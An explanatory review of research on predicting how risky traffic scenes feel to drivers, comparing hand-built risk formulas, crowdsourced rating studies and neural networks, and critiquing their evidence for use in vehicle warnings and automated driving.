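# Predicting drivers' perceived risk from video to guide vehicle warnings and control

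## What perceived-risk prediction is and what it is meant to do

Perceived-risk prediction uses a computer model to estimate how dangerous a traffic situation feels to a driver. Researchers ask people to rate the danger in driving scenes, usually on video, and then build a model that reproduces the ratings from information a car could gather on its own. They hope to use the model's score to trigger warnings or to make an automated vehicle drive more cautiously.

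Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h along a city street, 28 metres behind a van. The van slows to 25 km/h, and a pedestrian on the right walks towards the kerb. Tracking software turns recordings from the car's cameras and other sensors into a list of road users, each with a type, position, speed and heading, and updates the list about ten times a second. From the last second or so of this list and the car's own motion, a model predicts how risky a driver would find the situation, say 3 on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 4 (highest risk). If someone is driving and the warning threshold is 2, the car alerts them. If the car is driving itself, it slows a little sooner or moves away from the kerb.

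In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction*, Yang, Huang and Hu (2025) propose both uses. The warning would be a voice alert or a vibrating seat, and the automated response would adjust speed, acceleration and steering. They describe these uses in a few sentences at the end of the paper, and their experiment covers only the risk score.

### Perceived risk, measured danger and hazard perception

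The ego vehicle is the car from which raters view the road and for which the model computes risk. Perceived risk, which some papers call subjective risk, is how dangerous a person judges the situation to be. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (Huang, Yang and Hu, 2025) defines it as a person's assessment of how likely and how severe a harmful event is. In practice, its meaning depends on the rating task, which differs between studies. In that study, viewers held down one of five keys while the video ran, so every moment got a score. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), viewers were told to rate the most dangerous moment of each short clip.

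Still photographs are another option. *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision* (de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues, 2023) used them partly because ratings of video can be ambiguous. If the filmed driver brakes on approaching a busy junction, a viewer may give a low rating because the driver has responded to the hazard, or a high one because the junction is busy. Both ratings are reasonable, and a model trained on a mixture of them does not learn either way of judging risk well.

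Measured danger, which the papers usually call "objective risk", is an estimate of how likely or how severe a collision is that does not depend on anyone's judgement. Huang and colleagues explain that collisions are too rare to count scene by scene, so researchers use surrogate measures such as time to collision (TTC), the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. Our car closes on the van at 25 km/h, or about 7 metres per second, which gives a TTC of roughly four seconds. If the van had kept to 50 km/h, there would be no closing speed and no finite TTC, however short the gap. Time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, would still be two seconds. Objective measures of danger can therefore differ for the same scene. A risk field assigns danger to the whole space around a vehicle, using a formula in which danger decreases with distance, time or angle.

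Hazard perception is the skill of noticing a developing hazard in time. De Winter and colleagues describe the usual test, in which people watch video clips and press a key when they detect a hazard. A rating of perceived risk is instead a judgement, and two people can give the same rating for opposite reasons. An experienced driver who spotted a pedestrian early and has already eased off may rate the scene 1 out of 4, as may a novice who never saw the pedestrian.

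Who should get the warning depends on who is driving. The standard levels of driving automation, defined by the engineering body SAE International, run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). At Levels 0 to 2 the person is driving and must supervise constantly, even, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 the person is not driving while the system is engaged, though at Level 3 the car may prompt them to take over. Systems that only warn fall outside the scale because they automate none of the driving, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

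Yang and colleagues write about "conditional" automation, which is Level 3, yet they argue for warnings because they improve the driver's reaction time. That argument fits Levels 0 to 2 much better. For Level 3, de Winter and colleagues suggest that the car use the score to help decide whether it is safe to hand back control.

### Why psychologists think perceived risk governs driving

The idea that drivers respond to a sense of danger is much older than the neural networks used to predict it. Näätänen and Summala (1974), in *A model for the role of motivational factors in drivers' decision making*, proposed that a driver's desire to do something, such as overtake, competes with the subjective risk of doing it. According to the summary in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020), their theory defines perceived risk as the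 subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. Drivers correct their driving only when this risk passes a personal threshold, and below it they accept any speed or lane position. Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory replaces the threshold with a target. *Accident Models* (2011), in the ILO Encyclopaedia, likens the process to a thermostat, because drivers compare the risk they perceive with the amount they are willing to accept and adjust their driving to reduce the difference, speeding up if they feel too safe.

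Ray Fuller originally argued that drivers keep task difficulty within a preferred range, where difficulty depends on what the road demands and what the driver can currently manage. He expected drivers to feel risk only past a threshold. Lewis-Evans (2012), in *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour*, describes the experiment that changed Fuller's mind. Fuller and two colleagues showed people videos of roads at speeds rising in steps of 5 mph. Estimates of crash probability showed a threshold, but ratings of felt risk rose steadily with speed and correlated at 0.81 with ratings of difficulty. Fuller then based his theory on feelings of risk, which he argued drivers monitor all the time. Heikki Summala objected that viewers may have confused the questions about risk and difficulty.

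These disagreements matter for warning design. A system with a fixed threshold resembles Näätänen and Summala's driver, who feels little risk for most of a trip. Wilde's theory implies that a driver who trusts the warnings may feel safer and drive faster, cancelling the safety benefit. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites German taxis with anti-lock brakes, which had no fewer accidents than other taxis and were driven more carelessly.

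These psychological theories are not settled. Lewis-Evans found that reviews had complained for decades that they are too vague to test. If a theory says drivers have a preferred range but doesn't specify its width, any driver who fails to react can be said to still be within it. Kolekar and colleagues did make the threshold version precise enough to compute. Their simulated driver aims for a chosen speed while keeping a risk number under a limit, and it reproduced known driving habits such as cutting curves and slowing in narrow lanes. This makes perceived risk a workable control variable, though it does not establish that human drivers compute one.

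### The safety case, premise by premise

The claim that such a system would make driving safer needs four things to be true.

1. The ratings capture something real. People who see the same scene should broadly agree about it, which large rating studies can check. Their ratings should also match what people feel and do in a moving car, a question for simulators, test tracks and physiological recordings, and should bear some relation to measured danger. On New Zealand roads TARS's *Actual and Perceived Risk* (2013) reported good general agreement, with some situations significantly under-rated.
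2. A model can predict the ratings in traffic, and for drivers, that played no part in building it. The evidence comes from studies of formulas and neural networks, provided they test on fresh material.
3. The prediction comes early enough to act on. Only a study that forecasts a later rating, or measures the time between an alert and the hazard, can show this.
4. Acting on the prediction reduces crashes. That takes a comparison between drivers or vehicles with the system and without it. Because crashes are rare, most affordable trials will have to count near misses or braking times in their place.

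A high score on one premise does not show that the others hold. For example, a model could match risk ratings perfectly but sound its alert just as the driver starts to brake, which is too late to help.

The perceived-risk score represents what an attentive viewer would feel, so it could help a driver who is looking at a phone. A driver who already feels the danger does not need it. A warning based on TTC could also help the distracted driver, so researchers have to show that the perceived-risk model does better. Yang and colleagues trace many accidents to drivers who fail to perceive risk properly. If they are right, a model trained to copy drivers' perceptions may copy some of these failures.

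Predicting perceived risk is easier to justify as a way to improve comfort than as a way to improve safety. Huang and colleagues motivate their work by acceptance and trust, and de Winter and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle could slow down when its occupant would otherwise feel uneasy. If the goal is comfort, the ratings themselves matter, and making a vehicle feel safer achieves that goal even if the vehicle crashes as often as before.

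### "From video" and "prediction"

In papers described as predicting risk from driving video, often only the human raters watched any video. Huang and colleagues showed raters camera footage on three screens, taken from nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded driving. Their model's inputs were the positions, speeds, accelerations, angles and types of up to 30 nearby vehicles and 10 pedestrians, all supplied by the dataset, plus the ego vehicle's motion and a code for the type of road. Yang and colleagues, at the same university in Shanghai, also showed video to the raters but not to the model. The network built by He and colleagues also uses vehicle motion as its input.

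Some models start from images. De Winter and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf object detector on their photographs and computed risk from the number of people and the apparent size of other road users. Other models are given clean, ready-made positions and speeds, so their accuracy figures don't include the errors a tracker can make in a car, such as losing a pedestrian behind a parked van. These models also can't learn from details that a viewer may notice but positions and speeds don't capture, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone.

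In much of this literature, "prediction" means estimating a rating that people gave at the same moment as the input, rather than forecasting a later one. Huang and colleagues' network takes the second of data leading up to a given instant and outputs the rating for that instant. The risk formula that feeds it extrapolates other road users' motion up to four seconds ahead, assuming constant accelerations, but the network still estimates the present rating. He and colleagues reconstruct how perceived risk rose and fell during a motorway manoeuvre, then estimate that curve from vehicle motion. They do not forecast what a person will feel a few seconds later either. Such results help show whether a model can match people's ratings, but not how much warning time it could give.

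### How the studies measure success

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. De Winter and colleagues split their raters into two halves, and the halves' average ratings of each photograph correlated at 0.98. A single participant's ratings correlated with the group average at only 0.41, so a group's average ratings can be very consistent even when its members disagree. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a model that rates every scene two points too low can still reach a perfect 1, but its warnings would come late or not at all.

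Studies that sort scenes into risk levels tend to report the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. With five risk levels, researchers have to split the problem into two-way comparisons and average the results. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a warning system in a car has to use a specific one.

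Precision and recall describe what happens at the chosen threshold. Recall is the share of real hazards that set off an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that a real hazard follows. The remaining alerts are false alarms. Imagine 1,000 moments of driving, 20 of them hazardous, and a system that alerts on 18 of the 20 and on 49 of the other 980. Its recall is 90 per cent and its AUC could easily exceed 0.9. Yet 49 of its 67 alerts are false, a precision of 27 per cent. Rare hazards do this to any warning system. (When a study rates risk levels instead of hazards, its precision and recall refer to agreement with the raters, which is a different achievement.)

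Many of the networks are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a time series step by step and carry a memory forward. At each step, learned gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much information to add from the new measurements and how much to pass to the output. This lets an LSTM distinguish a van that has been 28 metres ahead for a minute from one that is 28 metres ahead now but was 50 metres ahead two seconds ago, as long as the input goes back that far.

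How researchers split their data can matter more than which network they choose. At ten samples a second, neighbouring moments are nearly identical. If a random split puts one in the training set and the next in the test set, the model can score well by memorizing the event. Event-level holdout prevents this by keeping every moment of a test event out of the training set. He and colleagues tested their network this way.

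## Formulas that compute perceived risk from positions and speeds

Researchers can write a formula by hand to turn a list of road users into a risk score. They start from a theory of what makes drivers uneasy, express it in distances and speeds, and adjust a few parameters until the results match people's answers or their steering.

### Closing speed alone

The simplest such formula is inverse time to collision (TTC), the closing speed divided by the gap. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a TTC of 3 seconds, so its inverse TTC is 0.33 per second. Unlike TTC, inverse TTC rises with danger, and it is zero when the gap is steady.

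Inverse TTC also corresponds to something the driver can see, which is how fast the vehicle ahead appears to grow relative to its current apparent size. A vehicle of width *W* at distance *d* takes up an angle of roughly *W*/*d* in the driver's view. As the gap shrinks, the angle grows, and its growth rate divided by its current size equals the closing speed divided by the gap. In the example, the vehicle ahead appears to grow at a rate of a third of its current size per second. A driver could notice that without knowing the speed or the distance. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2024) traces the idea to a 1976 theory of braking by the psychologist David Lee.

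When a car is 5 metres behind a van and both are doing 50 km/h, inverse TTC is zero, the same as on an empty road. But if the van brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car reaches its bumper 1.1 seconds later unless the driver reacts. Time headway does reveal the danger here, because it is only 0.36 seconds, and some studies of car following have used the two measures together. However, both use only distance and speed along a single line, so neither covers a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. Inverse TTC is also the same for a lorry as for an empty cardboard box at the same distance and closing speed.

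### Where the car might end up

The Driver's Risk Field of Kolekar and colleagues covers the width of the road as well as its length. The model gives every point on a grid ahead of the car one number for how strongly the driver believes the car might be there in the next few seconds, and another for how bad the consequences would be if it were. It multiplies the two, as Näätänen and Summala multiplied probability by consequence, and adds up the products over all the points.

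On a straight road, the belief at a point *s* metres ahead and *y* metres to the side is

belief = *p*(*s* − *vT*)² × exp(−*y*² / 2σ²), where σ = *ms* + *c*

Here *v* is the car's own speed and *T* is a look-ahead time. The first part is highest at the front of the car and falls to zero at *vT*, the distance the car will cover in that time. The second part is a bell curve that fades to either side. Its width σ starts at *c*, a quarter of the car's width, and grows with distance at a rate *m*. When the driver steers, the field bends along the predicted arc and widens, mostly on the outside of the bend.

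The costs form a separate map. Kolekar and colleagues assumed a cost of 0 for the lane and 500 for the ground beside it. They fitted the model to driving data to find the cost of another car, which was 2,500. They mention that a roadside tree might have a cost of 8,000.

The only speed in the formula is the driver's own, so a van 28 metres ahead adds the same amount of risk whether it is braking or pulling away. The field also extends only forwards, so a lorry closing in from behind adds none.

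### How hard it would be to avoid a collision

He, Happee and Wang base their model, potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD), on Fuller's idea that drivers feel more risk when the driving task is harder. PCAD measures the immediate change in velocity the car would need to get off a collision course.

The test for a collision course comes from pilots and sailors. If another craft stays at the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide. Because vehicles have width, PCAD uses the bearings between the front corners of the car and the rear corners of the vehicle ahead. If some of these bearings drift left and others right while the gap closes, the vehicles will collide. The model applies this test to every speed and direction the car could take to sort them into safe and unsafe velocities. It defines difficulty as the smallest change in velocity, in metres per second, that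 would bring the car to a safe one.

In the previous section's example, a car doing 50 km/h is 28 metres behind a van doing 25 km/h. Braking to the van's speed would require a velocity change of 6.9 metres per second. If both vehicles are two metres wide, steering past the van would require the car to move two metres sideways before the gap closes, a velocity change of only about 0.5 metres per second. PCAD uses the smaller change, so the difficulty is about 0.5 metres per second.

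This number is the same whether or not the driver has room to steer into. He, Happee and Wang modelled one other vehicle at a time and suggest that a combined set of safe velocities could handle several. They also acknowledge that drivers, unlike the formula, do not give braking and steering equal weight.

So far PCAD has the same gap as inverse TTC, because at equal speeds the difficulty is zero. To fix this, the model replaces each vehicle's actual velocity with a perceived one:

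perceived velocity = actual velocity + acceleration × anticipation time + allowance for the unexpected

The allowance accounts for the chance that the other driver suddenly brakes or swerves, or that the driver's own control is imprecise. It always points in the direction that brings the two vehicles together, and its size comes from a bell curve of possible speed changes. If the driver allows for the van suddenly slowing by 3 metres per second, the difficulty of steady following at 28 metres rises from zero to 0.2. PCAD then multiplies the difficulty by a power of the car's own speed and by the other vehicle's share of the combined mass, because a crash at high speed or with a lorry is worse.

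### How bad the crash would be

Severity is central to potential damage risk (PODAR), which Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *PODAR*. They treat perceived risk as the damage from an imagined collision, discounted for how far away it is. The model extrapolates everyone's motion a few seconds ahead. At each time step it supposes that the car hits each road user there and then, and calculates

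risk = ½(*M*₁ + *M*₂)*V*² × exp(−*At*) × exp(−*Bd*)

The first part resembles kinetic energy. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are "virtual" masses, which are real masses multiplied by a sensitivity factor, so a pedestrian's virtual mass can be larger than their real one. *V* is 70 per cent of the closing speed plus 30 per cent of the sum of the two vehicles' speeds, so it stays above zero when a car follows another at the same speed. The two exponentials reduce the damage as the time *t* until that step and the distance *d* between the vehicles' outlines at that step increase. PODAR then keeps only the largest value across all road users and time steps, to imitate a driver's limited attention.

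In 2014, Wang, Wu and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed the Driving Safety Field, which also borrows from physics. It sums a field around stationary objects, a field around moving ones and a term for driver behaviour. In *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception*, Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022) argue that this model and the Driver's Risk Field each account for the motion of only one of the two parties, which gives false results in some side-on conflicts. They also say that both models need a lot of calibration and computing. *Safety Space Index (SSI)* combines a risk field with a theory of psychological safe space and reports a 32.2 per cent improvement in correlation with car-following behaviour.

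### One street, four scores

The table applies four formulas to the van in three situations. The units differ, so only comparisons down a column mean anything.

| Situation | Inverse TTC (per second) | Driver's Risk Field (at the van's bumper) | PCAD (m/s) | PODAR (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m gap, car at 50 km/h, van at 25 km/h | 0.25 | 6,800 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 28 m gap, both at 50 km/h | 0 | 6,800 | 0.2 | about 0 |
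| 5 m gap, both at 50 km/h | 0 | 30,400 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The Driver's Risk Field calculation uses Kolekar and colleagues' estimates of *p* = 0.0064, *T* = 3.5 seconds, *m* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.5. At 50 km/h the field reaches 48.6 metres ahead. Its height at 28 metres is 0.0064 × (28 − 48.6)², or 2.7, and multiplying by the model's cost value for a car gives 6,800. The full score sums these products over every grid point the van covers, so it depends on the grid spacing. The PCAD column includes the allowance of 3 metres per second and leaves out the speed and mass weights. For PODAR, both vehicles weigh 1.8 tonnes, the prediction covers 4 seconds, and *A* and *B* are both 1. These round values for *A* and *B* are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that most drivers give damage two seconds or two metres away less than a fifth of its full weight.

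The formulas differ in which situation they score as riskiest. Tailgating the van at 5 metres scores highest in the Driver's Risk Field and PCAD, but PODAR scores closing in from 28 metres much higher, and inverse TTC gives tailgating a score of zero. Warning systems built on different formulas would therefore go off in different situations.

PODAR's score also depends heavily on how far ahead it predicts. The car would reach the van after just over 4 seconds. If PODAR predicts only 3 seconds ahead, as in Chen and colleagues' earlier work, the predicted gap is still 7 metres at the last step, and the score is nearly 400 times smaller.

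The steep distance discount causes this, and it probably shouldn't apply to a gap straight ahead. Chen and colleagues estimated *B* from obstacles beside the car's path, where a metre of clearance matters a great deal, but the formula applies the same discount ahead. Huang and colleagues vary the discount with direction in the formula that feeds their neural network, because drivers tolerate different gaps on different sides.

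The pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the car's centre line, walking towards the road at 1.4 metres per second. In the Driver's Risk Field, the bell curve is about half a metre wide at that distance, so the pedestrian is nearly six widths from the centre and adds almost nothing to the risk. PODAR assumes the pedestrian keeps walking, covering two metres in the 1.4 seconds before the car arrives and ending up in front of its right wing. The time discount leaves 24 per cent of the damage for the pedestrian, against 1.5 per cent for the van, so the pedestrian determines the score. PODAR would therefore produce many high scores on a busy pavement, even though most people who walk towards a kerb stop when they reach it.

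### Who the formulas were fitted to

Much of the evidence for these models comes from the same eight people, who took part in an earlier simulator experiment by Kolekar and colleagues. They drove down a straight road at 90 km/h until an obstacle suddenly appeared in one of 77 positions. They steered to avoid it and gave a spoken number, with no upper limit, in answer to the question "How much steering do you think you need, at this moment?" Each person encountered every obstacle position four times.

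Later papers treat that number as a rating of perceived risk, which is questionable. A driver may want to steer a lot without feeling in danger, or may be frightened by an obstacle that no amount of steering would avoid. The obstacles also appeared suddenly, and He, Happee and Wang warn that surprise may have added to the perceived risk.

The experiment gave the Driver's Risk Field its general shape. The parameter values used in the table come from one 25-year-old man, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times faster. Kolekar and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced his steering, speed and lane position in the normal runs, without using any ratings of risk. To match his faster driving, they changed the driver model's settings, for example raising its risk threshold from 3,000 to 5,200.

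Chen and colleagues fitted PODAR separately to each of the eight drivers by adjusting four numbers: the horizon, the two discounts and an overall scale. The original analysis of the same data needed 47 numbers per driver. On average, PODAR accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in steering (an *R*² of 0.93) and 88 per cent of the variation in spoken answers, though for one driver it accounted for only 70 per cent of the variation in spoken answers. But Chen and colleagues measured the fit on the same obstacles they had used to set the numbers, and they picked each driver's horizon by eye.

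More seriously, the experiment could not test PODAR's main idea. Every obstacle was stationary and had the same mass, and the car's speed never changed, so the imagined damage was the same in every case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that combining the speeds differently in *V* would not have changed the obstacles' relative damage. The good fit therefore supports the two discounts but does not test the virtual masses or the speed formula.

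In the fits, drivers' spoken answers reflected obstacles nearly 6 seconds ahead on average, while their steering in the first second reflected obstacles only about 4 seconds ahead. Drivers seem to have noticed distant risks before acting on them, so a warning system's risk score may rise earlier if it is fitted to what people say rather than to what they do.

PCAD has been tested the most broadly of the four. He, Happee and Wang used the obstacle data and a second simulator dataset, in which people supervised a Level 2 car on a motorway while other vehicles merged in front of it and braked. Participants rated the risk from 0 to 10 after each of 414 events. The researchers fitted each model to one dataset, then tested it on the other with the same parameters. The table below gives the root mean square error against individual ratings, with everything rescaled to 0–10. The regression in the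 last row uses only the logarithm of the gap and the braking of the vehicle ahead.

| Model | Merging, own parameters | Merging, parameters from obstacles | Obstacles, own parameters | Obstacles, parameters from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 2.25 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| Driver's Risk Field | 2.58 | 5.14 | 2.17 | 3.19 |
| Regression | 2.18 | 7.72 | 3.20 | 3.20 |

The regression and the Driver's Risk Field each slightly outperform PCAD on the dataset it was developed on. But PCAD hardly gets worse in a new setting, while the other two can fail badly. This is the best evidence here that a theory helps, because a model that had merely memorized one experiment would not transfer so well. However, both datasets cover only simulated straight roads with one other vehicle or obstacle.

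An error of more than two points is large on a ten-point scale. When He, Happee and Wang averaged the ratings for each type of event, PCAD accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in both datasets, so it predicts average ratings much better than one person's rating of one event. In their 2023 preprint, removing PCAD's allowance for the unexpected cut the variation it explained for merging vehicles from 90 to 58 per cent.

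PCAD can also produce a score for every moment, but He, Happee and Wang could not check those scores. Participants in the merging study reported risk continuously by pressing a sensor on the steering wheel, but they tended to press it in a fixed pattern whatever was happening on the road. The ratings for whole events cannot be used to check whether PCAD's score rises at the right moment.

### Readable terms and fixed weights

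The main advantage of a formula is that an engineer can find out why the risk score rose. If PODAR makes a car slow down, the engineer can look up which road user produced the largest value, how many seconds ahead it occurred, and how much damage the model predicted. A formula also needs little data, since 77 obstacles were enough to fit PODAR to one person. Formulas can be combined with learned models too, and Yang and colleagues feed a short form of PODAR into their neural network alongside other inputs.

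But a parameter may not measure what its name suggests. The look-ahead time in the Driver's Risk Field is meant to represent how far ahead the driver thinks. Kolekar and colleagues estimated it at 3.5 seconds, while He, Happee and Wang got 1.2 seconds from the merging data and 8.1 seconds from the obstacle data. People's foresight surely does not vary that much between simulators, so the parameter probably also reflects other differences between the experiments. PCAD's fitted anticipation time for the other vehicle is also odd, at 0.01 seconds. It is so short that the other vehicle's braking has almost no direct effect, even though the formula includes acceleration. A van braking at 8 metres per second squared is treated as only 0.08 metres per second slower than it is.

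Computing time is a smaller problem. PCAD took about 3 to 7 milliseconds per step for one other vehicle on a laptop-class processor. At that rate, 30 road users would take about 90 to 210 milliseconds per step, while updating ten times a second allows only 100, although faster code would help.

The four formulas also leave out most of what makes a street feel risky, and none has a term for rain, darkness or a red light. Kolekar and colleagues point out that their simulated driver would speed up at a junction, because the extra tarmac counts as free space. They suggest giving junctions, traffic lights and zebra crossings an artificial cost. That could work for each cue someone thinks of in advance, but someone also has to decide how high the cost of a zebra crossing should be compared with that of a parked car, and whether it should change when a pedestrian is standing beside the crossing.

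## Rating studies with hundreds or thousands of viewers

Much of the evidence for the formulas came from eight people in one simulator. With online surveys, researchers can show the same scene to hundreds of people and check whether they share a judgement of risk that a model could learn to predict.

### 210 photographs and 1,378 raters

De Winter and colleagues selected 210 photographs from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car driving around Karlsruhe, Germany. Equal numbers came from city streets, residential streets and other roads, including highways. Workers on a crowdsourcing site each saw a random 100 of the photographs and answered the question "As a driver, how risky would you judge this situation?" by moving a slider from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The job paid 25 US cents. After the researchers removed repeat attempts and careless answers, 1,378 people remained,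 and each photograph had about 650 ratings.

Single raters agreed with this crowd's average far less well than its two halves agreed with each other, and about one in twenty gave answers that had no relation to the average or ran against it. Averaging cancels out these individual differences, and the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing shows how quickly. If the ratings of two single people correlate at *r*, the average of *k* people has a reliability of

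reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Each half of the crowd supplied about 326 ratings per photograph. The formula gives the 0.98 found between the halves when *r* is about 0.13, so two people picked at random barely agree on which photographs look riskier. The average rating from two people would have a reliability of only 0.23, rising to 0.60 with ten people and 0.94 with a hundred. This supports De Winter and colleagues' criticism of earlier studies for relying on 8 to 14 raters, although trained raters who follow written rules should agree better than crowd workers rating quickly for 25 cents.

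To predict the average ratings, the researchers used two numbers from their object detector, YOLOv4: how many people it found, and the average size of the boxes it drew around road users. A linear regression on these two numbers correlated with the average rating at 0.62. Adding the car's speed at the moment of the photograph raised the correlation to 0.75. With risk on a scale of 0 to 100, the fitted formula is

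predicted risk = 34.9 + 2.3 × people + 0.05 × box size (pixels) − 0.70 × speed (m/s)

For two pedestrians and an average box size of 100 pixels, the formula gives 41 if the car was travelling at 5 metres per second and 31 if it was travelling at 20.

The formula's predictions correlated more strongly with the crowd's average than 98.6 per cent of the raters' own scores did. This comparison favours the formula, because the researchers fitted it to the average, while each rater gave a personal opinion. They also measured the correlation on the same 210 photographs they had used for fitting. Since many of these show the same drive a few seconds apart, a test on new streets would probably give a lower figure. De Winter and colleagues warn that counting people may work less well in cities where crowds walk on separate pavements.

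The formula's largest underestimate was for a photograph of a road that crosses a railway line. People rated it 50 on average, but the formula gave it 30 because the other road users were far away and the detector could not recognise a railway line.

### Why higher speed went with lower risk

In the regression, higher speed predicted lower perceived risk. The raters never saw how fast the car was going, but the driver in Karlsruhe went fast on straight, empty roads and slowed down for bends and busy streets. Speed therefore partly reflected how the driver had judged the road, including hazards the detector missed. One photograph shows a bend with no other road users. Raters found it riskier than a straight, empty road, and the driver had probably slowed down for the same reason.

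Photographs may exaggerate the negative correlation between speed and perceived risk. The photograph rated riskiest shows an oncoming car, and de Winter and colleagues think a video would have looked less alarming because viewers would have seen that their own car was almost stationary. But they also cite a study of dashcam clips at pedestrian crossings in which the correlations were still negative with video, at −0.45 and −0.52.

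This result is compatible with Fuller's experiment, which varied the speed on the same road. De Winter and colleagues compared different roads, each at the speed its driver had chosen, so their formula does not imply that speeding up makes a given street feel safer.

### From clip ratings to a risk curve

He and colleagues used video, and simulated 105 motorway events seen from an automated car. The events were of four types:

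- the vehicle ahead brakes hard
- a vehicle merges in front and then brakes hard
- a vehicle in the next lane moves across
- the automated car itself merges into dense traffic

Within each type, the researchers varied things such as the gap, the speed and how hard the other vehicle braked. They cut each event into five or six clips of six seconds. The 2,164 viewers, all licensed drivers, each watched 16 events and rated the most dangerous moment of every clip from 0 to 10. The 236 hours that He and colleagues report are total viewing time, and the events last about 55 minutes altogether.

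The final dataset holds 141,628 ratings, about 22 per cent fewer than these viewers must have given. He and colleagues dropped a viewer's ratings of an event if they correlated below 0.3 with the group's average pattern for that event. This removed viewers who weren't paying attention, but also those who found a different moment more dangerous. The remaining ratings therefore can't show how much viewers agree about when an event is dangerous.

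Following distance mattered far more to viewers than braking. In the hard-braking events, it accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the strength of the braking for less than 1 per cent. Viewers can't feel braking through a screen, which may explain part of the difference. Perceived risk peaked at 5.4 in a clip where the car only followed closely, and at 5.1 in one where the vehicle ahead braked. Inverse TTC would be about zero for the first clip.

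A single rating also hides how long the risk lasted. By He and colleagues' estimate, risk stayed at 5.4 throughout the close-following clip but averaged only 2.8 in the braking clip. To get such estimates, they rebuilt a continuous curve from the ratings:

risk at time *t* = baseline + a combination of bumps, one for each scripted manoeuvre

height of a bump, *s* seconds after its manoeuvre begins = weight × *s*^(α − 1) × exp(−*s*/β), scaled so that the peak equals the weight

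Each bump rises quickly and fades slowly. The constants α and β, which set its shape, come from a separate simulator study, and its start time comes from the event's script. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights, the baseline and the rate of recovery until the curve's peak in each clip roughly matches the rating. Where bumps overlap, the method usually uses a value close to the higher one instead of their sum.

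Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes 14 seconds into an event. A viewer rates the clip from 12 to 18 seconds at 6, and the next clip at 3. The risk curve starts rising at 14 seconds and peaks at a rating of 6. Risk is falling by 18 seconds, so the next clip is most dangerous at its start, and the curve must fall to 3 by then.

The ratings determine how high the curve goes, while the script and the assumed shape largely determine when it rises. He and colleagues say the curve should not be used to work out exactly when risk peaked within a clip. This is a serious limitation for a warning system, because its timing depends on when people start to feel in danger.

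### Checking the curve in a simulator

In the simulator study, 25 people supervised an automated car on a motorway and pressed a sensor harder as they felt more risk. To check the method, He and colleagues took nine merging-and-braking events that they had not used to set the shape of the bumps. They kept only the first and last sensor readings and the highest in each six-second stretch, then rebuilt the rest. The rebuilt curves differed from the recorded ones by an average of 0.29 points on the ten-point scale, with an average rank correlation of 0.72.

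This shows that the method can fill in missing readings, at least for the same 25 people in the same type of event. It is weaker evidence that the curves reflect what people felt, because the readings appear to come from the merging study used to test PCAD, which had the problem of fixed pressing patterns. A curve with a fixed shape would match such readings well even if the pressing had little to do with felt risk.

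The researchers also recorded pupil size and heart rate. Across the nine events, the height of the curve's peaks was not significantly correlated with pupil size (correlation 0.47, *p* = 0.21) or heart rate (correlation −0.35, *p* = 0.36). Nine events are too few to show whether a relationship exists.

Shifting the recordings in time improves their match with the curves, but the body measurements still offer only weak support for them. He and colleagues shifted each recording by up to three seconds in either direction to find its best match. For pupils, the median best correlation was 0.79, and the match was statistically significant in four of the nine events. At the median, pupils widened 0.4 seconds before the curve rose, and heart rate followed it by 2.5 seconds. He and colleagues interpret this as fast arousal, then a conscious report, then a slower response from the heart. However,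 the heart-rate match was significant in only three events, and heart rate did not lag behind the curve in any of them.

### Predicting the curve from vehicle motion

He and colleagues then trained a neural network to estimate the curve from the vehicles' motion. Its inputs are 18 measurements, such as gaps, speeds, accelerations and the braking needed to avoid a crash, each as a current value and as a five-second average. They tested it in four rounds, each time training on about three quarters of the events and testing on the rest. They also refitted PCAD and the Driver's Risk Field to the same training events.

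| Model | Average error on held-out events (0–10 scale) | Numbers fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.51 | about 1 million |
| PCAD | 1.62 | 7 |
| Driver's Risk Field | 2.12 | 4, plus a scaling factor |

The network's lead is large, but the test favours it in two ways. First, most events are nearly identical to at least one other. For example, three hard-braking events share the same gap and speed and differ only in how hard the vehicle ahead brakes, which hardly affected the ratings. When one was in the test set, at least one of the others was in the training set. Second, the method makes the curves fade slowly, which a network with a million adjustable numbers can learn, whereas the formulas respond to the current positions and speeds.

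The ranking of the two formulas also depends on the measure. In all 78 events that involved merging or a lane change, the Driver's Risk Field correlated better with the curve than PCAD did, even though its overall error was larger. It followed the curve's rises and falls more closely, but its values were off. Better scaling might correct some of that error, so an engineer choosing a formula for warnings shouldn't rely on the error figures alone.

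An error of 0.51 is small next to a peak of 5 or 6, but most moments were much calmer. In the hard-braking events, the middle third of moments fell between 1.85 and 2.51. The network can therefore identify serious events much better than it can distinguish between similar levels of mild unease.

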